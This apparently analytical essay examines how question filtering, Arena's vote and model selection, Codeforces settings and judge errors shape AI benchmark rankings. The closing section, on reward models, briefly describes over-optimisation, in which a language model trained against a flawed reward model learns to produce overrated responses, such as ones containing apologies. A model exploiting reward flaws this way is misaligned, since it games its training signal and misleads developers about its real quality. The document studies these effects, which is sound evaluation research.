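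The filter models all scored above zero on the finished exam: GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the models' answers, and warn that small gains near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Guessing also matters, because about 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options. Random guessing on those alone would earn up to 4.8%, and three of the four filter models scored less than that.

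These scores don't show how much the filter hurt the models used in it, because a strong model can outrank a weak one despite a large handicap. o1 was a filter model, yet it beat both Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Grok 2, which was not a filter model and scored only 3.0%. On the text-only questions, o3-mini, an OpenAI model like o1, scored 13.4%, while DeepSeek-R1, which is unrelated to the filter models, scored 8.5%. Only a comparison with unfiltered questions could show the size of the handicap.

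Wrong answer keys were also a known risk here. Reviewers did not have to fully verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, so Phan and colleagues later invited the public to report errors and hired students to solve a sample of the questions.

Language models can now answer many of the exam's questions. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 second with 54.9%. The best score is probably higher now, since Anthropic released an upgrade in November, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the full exam among its legacy evaluations and uses a subset of 1,000 questions in its main index.

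In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a deliberate counterpart, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026). Its questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues filtered candidate questions using five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Flash-Lite. Each model tried each question four times, and a question could stay if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They then built families of four related prompts from the questions that also met their other criteria.

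This filter is far weaker than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. If all five models get a question right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 tries is 64%. Unsurprisingly, then, the top five models get 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. When a model has to answer all four prompts in a family correctly, and do so repeatedly, the top five score from 80.5% to 92.4%. The leader is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

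Only one of the five panel models came from OpenAI, so questions that expose a weakness peculiar to OpenAI's models were less likely to enter the test. This may have helped GPT-6.2 Astra slightly, but the model is also one of the strongest available, and its lead alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

### What a vote on the panel costs

In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) proves that a model can't gain from having its own results used in this kind of filtering. Suppose a benchmark keeps a question if fewer than four of eight models solve it, and the eighth model could be either M or an outside model. The choice matters only for questions that exactly three of the other seven solve and on which M and the outside model get different results. Among these, using M instead of the outside model adds the questions that M fails and removes the ones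 that M solves.

For example, say the panel with the outsider keeps 200 questions, of which M solves 80, or 40%. Replacing the outsider with M adds 10 questions that M fails and removes 12 that it solves, so M now solves 68 of 198, or 34%. The proof holds for any panel, threshold and pool, but only if M is scored on the same answers used to filter the questions. With new answers, M's score could in principle rise.

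Li measured how much models lose by being on the filtering panel, using stored results from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. The panels were random, and tasks were selected by the rule behind the benchmark's "Hard" subset. A panel member lost 4.07 percentage points with eight models on the panel and 0.39 points with 96. When Li scored the members on the same tasks in a different prompt format, the loss with eight models fell to 1.24 points. Regression to the mean would produce a smaller loss on fresh answers, though the change of format may also have contributed.

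A filter can also affect models that never voted. Li compared panels of eight models that had four members from one line, such as Qwen, with panels that had only one. On the tasks that the concentrated panels kept, the line's other models lost a further 0.66 points on average. The effect was small but appeared clearly in six of the seven lines.

MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the academic test MMLU, dropped questions that more than half of eight filter models answered correctly. Four of the eight came from the Llama 2 line. Li had separate MMLU results for five of them. On the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept, these five scored 1.68 points lower than other systems of similar accuracy. Llama-2-13b scored 5.36 points lower than expected, while Yi-6B scored about a point higher. In a similar comparison on MMLU-Pro's own questions, the filter models scored 1.57 points lower, but about one in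 seven random groups of other systems did at least as badly, so this is much weaker evidence.

When Li included models derived from the filter models, 36 pairs clearly reversed order between the full set of MMLU questions and those MMLU-Pro kept. The model that fell behind was always a descendant of Llama 2. But among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the kept questions and were either filter models or unrelated to them, only seven of 595 pairs changed order, no more than random sets of questions would produce. The damage was therefore mostly confined to one family and to models close to guessing. A later review also removed some questions, and Li couldn't separate its effect from the filter's.

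### Why filter anyway, and how to limit the damage

When every good model scores 95% on a benchmark, most of its questions are ones they all answer correctly. Filtering removes those questions, so the same number of expert-written questions can reveal larger differences. Filtering also keeps the test useful for longer. Phan and colleagues note that leading models already exceeded 90% on MMLU when their exam was released. Scores on the exam started in the single digits and low teens, and the best score took more than a year to reach 55.5%. The unfairness to the filter models also matters less with time, since few people still need to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although any handicap for their successors remains.

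Filtering against several unrelated models is a partial remedy. Phang and colleagues suggest using a diverse group of adversaries, but expect this to cost more and still select questions with disputed labels. In Li's experiments, enlarging a random panel reduced the disadvantage a model suffered from its own vote, but not the disadvantage from its relatives' votes, because larger panels contained more relatives. Choosing models from different lines therefore matters as well as adding more models.

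An evaluator can also leave the filter models out of the ranking, or at least mark them. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety for Japanese-language models, lists its filter models alongside the models it ranks. Only Claude Sonnet 4 is on both lists, but the ranking includes other versions from all five filter families, so removing exact matches would still leave related models in. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) applies a stronger check to a secure-programming benchmark built partly by language models. It built 40 more scenarios with entirely different models and compared the two sets, using models that had built neither as a control. The rank correlation was above 0.9, and no builder model showed a systematic bias on its own scenarios. Developers of a filtered benchmark could run the same test by filtering one pool twice with unrelated panels of models.

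None of these steps shows how the models compare on the questions the filter removed. To find out, the evaluator has to keep a random sample of the original pool and score every model on it. Suppose a filter removes 80% of the questions, and model A trails model B by four percentage points on the remaining 20%. A is still more accurate overall if it leads by more than one point on the removed questions.

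## Selection in public AI leaderboards

Visitors to Arena, the best-known public ranking of language models, type whatever prompts they like. Arena doesn't filter these prompts against particular models or search for ones on which two models disagree, so its scores avoid the main problem of a maximum discrepancy competition, which picks different extreme items for each pair of models. But visitors, companies and Arena's own rules still determine which prompts, pairings and models count, and each of these choices can change the ranking.

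### How Arena turns votes into ranks

The research group LMSYS launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and the company Arena, formerly LMArena, now runs it. In the procedure that *Chatbot Arena* introduced, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes for the better one and only then learns the models' names. Arena ignores votes cast after the visitor has seen the names.

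Arena picks the two models in each comparison. In April 2026, it still said that it might show new and leading models more often. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, mentions only adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. Arena converts the votes into scores by fitting a Bradley-Terry model, counting each tie as half a win for both models.

Longer and more heavily formatted answers can win votes for their appearance alone. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024) introduced "style control", which adjusts for an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. The log-odds that model $i$ beats model $j$ on a prompt become

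$$s_i-s_j+\sum_f \beta_f x_f,$$

where $x_f$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $f$, and the fit estimates the weights $\beta_f$ along with the scores. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the weight for length absorbs that advantage.

A style-controlled score estimates which model people would prefer if both answers looked alike, not which one they actually preferred. This keeps models from ranking higher merely by writing more, but it may also lower the score of a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful material. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the search leaderboard would use ordinary Bradley-Terry scores for the time being, because style had different effects there.

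Arena now publishes a raw rank and a rank spread for each model. The raw rank is the model's position by score, without ties. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. Suppose three models have intervals of 1492–1508, 1487–1503 and 1472–1488. The first model's interval overlaps only the second's, so its spread is 1 to 2. The second's overlaps both others, so its spread is 1 to 3. The third model's spread is 2 to 3.

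Rank spreads can be very wide on a leaderboard with fewer votes. The top model on the October 2026 maths leaderboard had a spread of 1 to 29. According to Sargent and colleagues, the top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each. A reader choosing a model for maths therefore had little reason to prefer the first-ranked model to the tenth.

### Selection without a search for disagreement

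Arena's prompts are a sample of what its visitors ask, rather than of what all language model users ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of one released set of 33,000 conversations, in which dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes. According to the paper, the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

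Arena then removes some of the votes. One filter, strengthened in July 2025, limits how many copies of the most frequent prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes. Another removes conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to, which are less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025, a third has removed voters with statistically anomalous patterns. All three are sensible, but the first also changes what the ranking measures. If thousands of people really ask the same question, a ranking for typical use should arguably count it thousands of times.

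A larger change came in May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from battles that interrupt ordinary chats with a single model. These battles have longer and harder prompts, more of them about coding, and no ties. The votes were also biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to its statistical fit. These terms can remove the biases, but they don't restore the old mixture of prompts. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* showed that models differ in what they are good at, so a change in the prompts can change a model's score even if the model stays the same.

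One of Arena's newer leaderboards had a more serious selection problem, which Arena found and corrected itself. Agent Arena ranks models that carry out tasks, and its "steerability" score originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. Suppose that in 100 sessions each, users point out two mistakes by model P, which fixes one, and 40 by model Q, which fixes 30. Q scores 75% and P 50%, although Q leaves ten mistakes unfixed and P leaves one. The score counted only sessions in which the model had already made a mistake, so avoiding mistakes did not raise it. Since September 2026, Arena has scored every turn it can judge.

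### Private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed criticism of how Arena selects models and pairings. It draws on two million battles and 243 models. Several of its writers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and Arena has an interest in defending its ranking, so the evidence matters more than either side's conclusions.

The central criticism is that a company can privately test many variants and publish only the best score, which reflects luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues counted 27 anonymous variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including Arena's image leaderboard. They counted ten from Google.

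The benefit depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose a company tests ten identical copies of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 Elo points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best copy's score will be about 15 points too high on average. If the variants differ in quality, the best score will be higher still, but part of that gain is real.

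Singh and colleagues simulated this choice and report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena correctly replied that these numbers depend on the variance chosen for the simulation, not on Arena's data. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports that order of magnitude. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical copies would exceed the true score by about 14 points.

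Arena also argues that the bias fades as new votes arrive. If a score combines 3,000 votes from the test with 3,000 new ones, about half the bias remains, and it disappears only if the test votes no longer count. Even 11 points can matter when scores near the top of a leaderboard are close.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the scores are consistent with equal quality. The copies were indeed equally good, but a company can exploit such a chance difference by publishing the higher score. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

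Arena regards helping a company find its best variant as a benefit of private testing. That is a fair defence if every company can test equally many variants and the best one is better in general, but it may be better only at winning votes. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta released a different version to the public. Under Arena's current policy, a company that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

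The two sides also disagree about which developers knew they could test several variants. Singh and colleagues call the practice undisclosed and found no private models from academic laboratories. Arena points to a policy from 1 March 2024, in which LMSYS (2024) described preview testing with both open-source and commercial developers. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. But in the same reply, Arena promised to state explicitly in a future policy that every company may test multiple variants, which suggests the earlier wording was not clear enough.

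Arena has since changed its rules, though less than its critics wanted. It first planned to mark a score as provisional only if more than ten models had been tested at once. The "preliminary" label it introduced in September 2025 applies regardless of how many variants a company has tested. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit the number of variants tested at a time, to three for example, but the current policy includes neither change.

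### Unequal sampling and retired models

Singh and colleagues found that on some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. They estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data, OpenAI 20.4%, and 83 open-weight models together 29.7%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. It also disputed the paper's figure of 8.8% for open models and gave its own figure of 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's open-weight models gives 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

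Uneven sampling affects both the scores and the data that companies receive. In July 2025 Arena announced an improved version of its weighting, which can correct the scores as long as every pair of models is still compared on the same mixture of prompts.

Weighting does not address companies' access to data. Companies that serve their own models see every prompt sent to those models, and many prompts are repeated. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To test whether such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. As the share of Arena data increased, win rates against Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a broad academic test, did not improve (66.5%,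 64.4% and 65.9%).

Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses a language model as its judge instead of human votes, so a relative gain of 112% there doesn't mean a similar gain on the leaderboard. This objection casts doubt on how large the leaderboard gain would be, but not on whether there would be one. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena's prompts helps with similar prompts and hardly at all elsewhere.

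The third charge is that many models stopped appearing in battles without notice. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 models as silently retired, while the official list of retired models had 47. About 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones no longer appeared, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. Arena promised to mark retired models, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* provides for a public list from 15 June 2025.

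Listing retired models shows which ones were removed but doesn't correct the bias their removal can cause in the ratings. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and only 20% on another. If the tasks are evenly mixed, B's win rate is 55%, a lead of about 35 Elo points. But if D is retired while nearly all the prompts are of the first kind, B's measured lead can reach 382 points. In the simulation, D's retirement left B and another model rated too high and the other two too low. Reweighting the votes can't correct this because there are no recent votes on D.

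Arena keeps the old battles of retired models in its calculation, which avoids the changes in rank that deleting them can cause. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) deleted the most influential of 64 models, along with all its battles, from an older set of Arena votes. This removed 6.2% of the votes, moved 28 models in the ranking and changed five of the top ten places.

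### Several public entries from one company

A company can also benefit from luck without private testing, by releasing several nearly identical models and letting Arena rank them all. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can help the company even if every vote follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which real Arena votes do not quite do. Each copy is scored on its own votes, so it has its own chance of a lucky score. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each company has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%.

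Hays and colleagues then ran simulations based on Arena's scores from 1 January 2026. With just one extra copy, some models gained seven places or more. The gains were larger on leaderboards such as coding, where each pair of models had about 30 votes or fewer. Luck can move a model this far because the scores are close together. The first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, a gap of 56 Elo points, or about three points per place.

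Marking scores as preliminary doesn't help here, since every copy is public and keeps its own votes. Hays and colleagues propose instead that each company rank its own models in advance, and that no model be allowed to score higher than any model its company ranked above it. Suppose two identical copies score 1510 and 1490. The company's best score is 1510 if it happened to rank the luckier copy first, but both copies get 1490 if it ranked the other first. On average its best score is 1500, the same as it could expect from one copy.

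Under the proposal, if a company's best model has bad luck, its lower-ranked models also lose points, and a company might misreport the order of its models to protect one that could win a smaller leaderboard. One version limits these problems by ignoring the company's order for any two models whose confidence intervals no longer overlap.

### How few votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how many votes an analyst would have to remove to change which model ranks first. Testing every subset of votes would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models' scores, removed the votes with the largest effects and refitted the scores.

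| Data | Votes or games | Removals that change first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 |

The two Chatbot Arena votes, 0.003% of the total, put one version of GPT-4 ahead of another. In those votes, the second-placed version lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have unusual influence because a vote pulls on a score by the difference between the actual and the predicted result. A loss in a match that the model had a 90% chance of winning pulls almost twice as hard as a loss in an even match.

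The finding concerns the two most damaging votes among 57,477, not two random votes. It also depends on the two leading models being nearly tied, which a confidence interval should already show. MT-bench, which used 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much more robust, though it compared only six models.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the test to adding and reversing votes. On nearly the same Arena data, their search needed five removals or three reversals to change first place. Fewer changes might also be enough, so Huang and colleagues' smaller number doesn't contradict this result. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also set a stricter condition, that the lower model must end up ahead by more than the confidence intervals allow. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place, this raised the number of removals needed from two to 19. Across all their datasets, the stricter condition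 required about 13 times as many changes.

The overall ranking is far less fragile than individual models' positions. After the 30 most damaging reversals that Oyarhoseini and colleagues found, Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was about 0.985, so about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models had changed order. Random changes had almost no effect.

However, people with a stake in the ranking don't act at random. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated deliberate manipulation on about 100,000 public Arena votes for 55 models. A single strategy raised some models by 15 to 20 places, and a combination raised a model by up to 45. The live leaderboard has many more votes and filters out some suspicious ones, so gains this large should be harder to achieve there.

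### Elo ratings from programming contests

Selection can distort a rating even when no human preferences are involved. Codeforces is a website where people compete to solve programming problems, and companies often report the ratings their language models would earn there. An evaluator places the model among the human contestants and finds the Elo rating that would predict its finishing position. The initial report on DeepSeek-R1 gave it a rating of 2,029, and a later report gave the same version 1,530.

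Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, tested five models on eight contests to see what could cause such differences. Codeforces penalises wrong attempts made before a correct one, so the order in which an evaluator submits a model's attempts affects its rating. Submitting the correct program first instead of last raised one model's rating in one contest by 394 points. The typical effect was much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, it averaged 17 points with the fewest attempts and 70 with the most.

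The choice of contest made a larger difference. DeepSeek v3.1 rated 1,122 points higher in the second division (2,070) than in the fourth (948). Elo is supposed to adjust for the strength of opponents, so a model of fixed ability should get roughly the same rating in both. Part of the gap is probably chance, because there were only two contests per division and the models' ratings varied between runs. MiniMax-M2, for example, averaged 1,832 over the eight contests in one run and 1,483 in another.

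Zheng and colleagues conclude that ratings from different evaluations are comparable only if the settings are the same. An evaluator who tries several settings and reports only the highest rating gets the same kind of advantage as a company that publishes the best of its private variants.

### Prompts chosen to separate models

A leaderboard with wide uncertainty intervals can narrow them by collecting more votes or using prompts that distinguish models better. Huang and colleagues recommend better prompts as one remedy for fragile rankings and suggest filtering out uninformative ones. They cite work on automatic benchmarks in which separability is a main design goal, meaning that the gaps between models should be wide enough to detect with a smaller sample.

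In November 2025, Arena introduced Arena Expert, a leaderboard based on the 5.5% of prompts that require the deepest and most specific reasoning. An older category, Hard, contains about a third of all prompts. Arena says the expert prompts separate models more sharply. It selects them by the reasoning they require, not by how models answer them, which is a much milder form of selection than searching for prompts on which models disagree.

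Prompts that separate two models more sharply do not necessarily give a better estimate of their overall ranking. Suppose A beats B on 55% of 900 everyday prompts, and B beats A on 80% of 100 expert ones. A is slightly ahead overall, with 515 wins out of 1,000. A hundred votes on expert prompts would show B clearly ahead, with a confidence interval of roughly 72% to 88% for its win rate. A hundred votes on random prompts would usually be inconclusive, and it would take about 4,300 to show that A's overall win rate of 51.5% is above one half. Votes on expert prompts are a quick and reliable way to compare the models on those prompts. Publishing the result on a separate leaderboard, as Arena does, is the right way to use it.

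Arena-Hard is a more difficult case because people use it to predict the main ranking. According to Singh and colleagues, its curators chose 500 challenging prompts from Arena by criteria such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge, and its results correlate 98.6% with Arena's human rankings. But Arena said in its reply that results on the benchmark are not representative of the leaderboard.

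These positions are compatible. A high correlation across existing models shows that models which do well on one ranking usually do well on the other, but a particular change to a model need not raise both scores. For example, training on Arena's prompts might lead a model to write answers that the automatic judge scores highly, raising its Arena-Hard score without a comparable gain in human votes.

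The same caution applies to AutoEvals, a newer form of evaluation that Arena announced in its *Product Changelog* in July 2026. AutoEvals rank language models with reward models based on millions of users' preferences. This makes it easy to compare models on almost any set of prompts, but the ranking depends on how well the reward models predict human votes on those prompts.

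## Judge errors and intended use in ranking reward models

Developers need to know which reward model to trust before they train or rank a language model with it. They usually measure each reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of items with known answers. A discrepancy competition instead relies on a judge's verdicts on contentious items. Its ranking therefore depends on the judge's mistakes and on whether contentious items resemble the ones a reward model scores in use.

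### Benchmarks with known answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real chatbot users. On most items, the reward model scores four responses and must give the highest score to the only correct one, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Five groups of items cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), maths, safety and staying on topic. A sixth group, called Ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring any one right answer.

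Malik and colleagues used programs to check the instruction items and verified every maths item by hand. For factual items, two language models had to assign the same label.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) focuses on subtle errors. GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response for most items, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger model's writing. In one pair about Schrödinger's cat, the responses differ only in that the wrong one says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored them 4.47 and 4.48, and gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong response. Each response comes in three styles, from concise to long and formatted. "Hard accuracy" is measured on the comparisons in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style. Of the 20 reward models with the best overall results, 13 had a hard accuracy below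 the 50% expected from guessing.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last in the competition run by Luo and colleagues but has the highest score, 84.1%, in Malik and colleagues' table of top models. Seven of the ten competitors appear in that table, and the rank correlation between their competition results and their table scores is −0.32. With seven models, the negative correlation could easily be due to chance, but it is not evidence that the two rankings agree.

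In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on pairs of responses from the same language model, one verifiably correct and the other wrong. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the competition's winner, chose the correct response 56% of the time. ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which came fifth and sixth in the competition, both did so 61% of the time.

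Part of the conflict may come from how the correct choice is defined. Luo and colleagues told their judge to weigh seven criteria, including accuracy, conciseness and depth, and to choose one response even if the two were equally good. One selected question asks what happens if a single lemming jumps off a cliff. Both responses explain that lemming mass suicide is a myth. A Skywork model scored the shorter response higher, while the judge chose the more comprehensive one. This disagreement counts against the Skywork model in the competition, but it could equally reflect the judge's bias towards length.

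### Random errors by the judge

Suppose reward model A is right on a share $w$ of the items it disputes with B, and the judge picks the wrong response with probability $e$ on every item. A wins when it and the judge are both right or both wrong, so its measured win share is

$$w'=w(1-e)+(1-w)e,\qquad\text{or}\qquad w'-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\left(w-\tfrac12\right).$$

With random judge errors in 5% of comparisons, a true win share of 90% appears as 86%, and A's Elo lead falls from 382 points to 315. With 30% error, the share appears as 66% and the lead falls to 115. Random errors move the measured share towards one half, but not past it as long as the judge is right more often than not. They also increase the number of verdicts needed to detect a small lead. That number grows in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the error rate, so it is about 1.2 times as large at 5% error and more than six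 times as large at 30%.

With more than two reward models, random error can also change the order if its rate varies between pairs. If A beats C on 90% of disputed items and the judge errs on 30% of them, A's measured win share is 66%. If B beats C on only 80% but the judge errs on 5%, B's measured share is 77%. B then looks stronger than A against the same opponent. In a discrepancy competition, every pair has its own items, so the judge's error rate can differ from pair to pair.

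Disputed items also tend to be harder to judge. Suppose 90% of a pool are clear cases, on which each of two reward models is right 99% of the time, and 10% are close calls, on which each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the models disagree on 2% of the clear cases and 48% of the close calls, so close calls make up 73% of the disputed items. A judge who errs on 1% of clear cases and 25% of close calls would be wrong on 3.4% of the whole pool but on 18.5% of the disputed items.

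The judge may make fewer errors on the sharpest disagreements between reward models. A large disagreement requires at least one model to have a strong preference, and sometimes that preference is an obvious mistake that any competent judge can spot. An evaluator who samples from all disagreements, to avoid the bias of taking only the sharpest, may therefore have to accept more errors from the judge.

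### Errors that favour one reward model

Judge errors distort a ranking more when they favour one model. Suppose reward models A and B disagree on 100 items, and A is right on 60 of them. If the judge wrongly sides with B on 15 of those 60, perhaps because it and B both overrate long responses, and makes no other errors, A wins only 45 items and ranks below B. If the same 15% error rate applied randomly across all 100 items, A would still lead, with 57 wins on average.

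If all of a judge's errors go against the better reward model, they lower its win share by the full error rate. A judge who is wrong 5.5% of the time can therefore reverse the ranking of two models when the better one's true win share is below 55.5%, a lead of up to 38 Elo points.

Such shared errors have several plausible sources. Malik and colleagues had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own base model or its relatives. A judge from the same family could share this bias. A reward model can also learn a judge's mistakes from its training data. One dataset that Malik and colleagues used contains 270,000 preferences chosen by GPT-4o. If GPT-4o were also the judge, a reward model that had learned its errors would be marked correct when it repeated them.

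### How accurate model judges are

Luo and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4, GLM-4-Plus and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the human majority on 200 selected items. Claude agreed with the majority on 94.5% of them, GLM-4-Plus on 93.0%, and Gemini on 92.5%. This is strong evidence that the judges were adequate for large gaps, because the items were the same kind of contentious items used in the ranking. With 200 items, the plausible range for Claude's figure is about 90% to 97%.

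At an error rate of 5.5%, about 25 of the competition's 450 verdicts would be wrong. Even if all 25 had gone against the last-placed model, correcting them would raise its agreement rate only from 25% to about 52%, still far below the winner's 92%. But only 11 Elo points separate the fourth and fifth models, so a few one-sided errors could swap their ranks.

The same figures show that the model judges make similar mistakes. Claude differed from the human majority on 11 items and Gemini on 15, but the two differed from each other on only 10. Since each item has two options, both models differed from the majority on $(11+15-10)/2=8$ items. Independent errors would be expected to coincide on fewer than one. The humans may have been wrong on some of the eight, but if they weren't, replacing Claude with Gemini would leave most of Claude's errors in place. Luo and colleagues offer the high agreement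 between model judges as evidence of robustness, but these shared errors make it weaker support than the agreement with people.

Judges do much worse on some other hard items. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 89.8% of the maths items right but only 61.9% of the precise-instruction items. Claude Opus 4 got 74.9% and 41.9%. Each item had four options, so the error rates aren't directly comparable with those for pairs. While building the factual items, Malik and colleagues discarded about 30% because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed about which response was correct. Model judges tend to agree on the remaining items, so error rates on these items may understate how often judges err.

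The pairs that Frick and colleagues used allow a direct measurement of the judge's error rate. Claude 3.5 chose the correct response in 86% of maths pairs but only 54% of coding pairs, with an average of 68% over five subjects. A different prompt lowered the average to 59%. Newer judges should do better, but large differences between subjects may not show in a single agreement figure. An evaluator should therefore check the judge separately on each kind of item that the search selects.

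### What optimisation does to a reward model

Even a perfect judge would not settle which reward model errors matter. Developers often use a reward model for best-of-$n$ selection, in which a language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. They also use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), often with the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Both methods favour high-scoring responses, including those that the reward model overrates.

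*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the result as over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising during training while the real quality of the responses eventually falls. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

Suppose 1% of a language model's responses have a flaw that makes a reward model score them above every good response, and the reward model ranks all other responses correctly. Its accuracy on random pairs is about 98%, because it errs only when exactly one of the two responses is flawed. When it picks the highest-scoring of 16 responses, it picks a flawed one 15% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the 16 has the flaw. With 256 responses, it picks a flawed one 92% of the time. Another reward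 model that misorders only bad responses could have an accuracy of 90% and still pick a good response nearly every time.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes Gao and colleagues' standard set-up for studying over-optimisation. A large "gold" reward model, used in place of people, labels the data for training smaller "proxy" reward models. As a language model is optimised against a proxy, its gold score typically rises at first and then often falls.

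Training can also be slow even when the reward model is accurate. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that this happens if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the language model is likely to write. If $V$ is the average variance of those scores, the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, so a thousandfold smaller variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. Accuracy and win shares depend only on which response scores higher, so neither measures this variance.

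Razin and colleagues then trained a small language model with several reward models, using ArmoRM as the stand-in for human preferences. Improvement after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with score variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on responses from other language models. The negative correlation is partly due to their inclusion of a perfectly accurate reward model with deliberately compressed scores. The average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94 with improvement, so accuracy still matters. For best-of-$n$, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

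### The argument for disputed items

The case for ranking reward models by their disputes is that when developers optimise a language model against a reward model, its responses shift towards ones the reward model overrates. Another reward model usually won't overrate the same responses, so the two will disagree sharply about them. On this argument, the reward model that wins more of the sharp disagreements has fewer errors to exploit and will produce a better language model.

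The evidence on over-optimisation supports the premise that optimisation finds overrated responses, but it is much less clear that a search for disagreement finds the same responses. Optimisation moves towards a reward model's highest scores, whereas a large disagreement can come from a very low score. In the competition's question about light from hot metals, ArmoRM gave one response 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training a model to score well on ArmoRM would steer it away from that response, so an error in the score would matter little.

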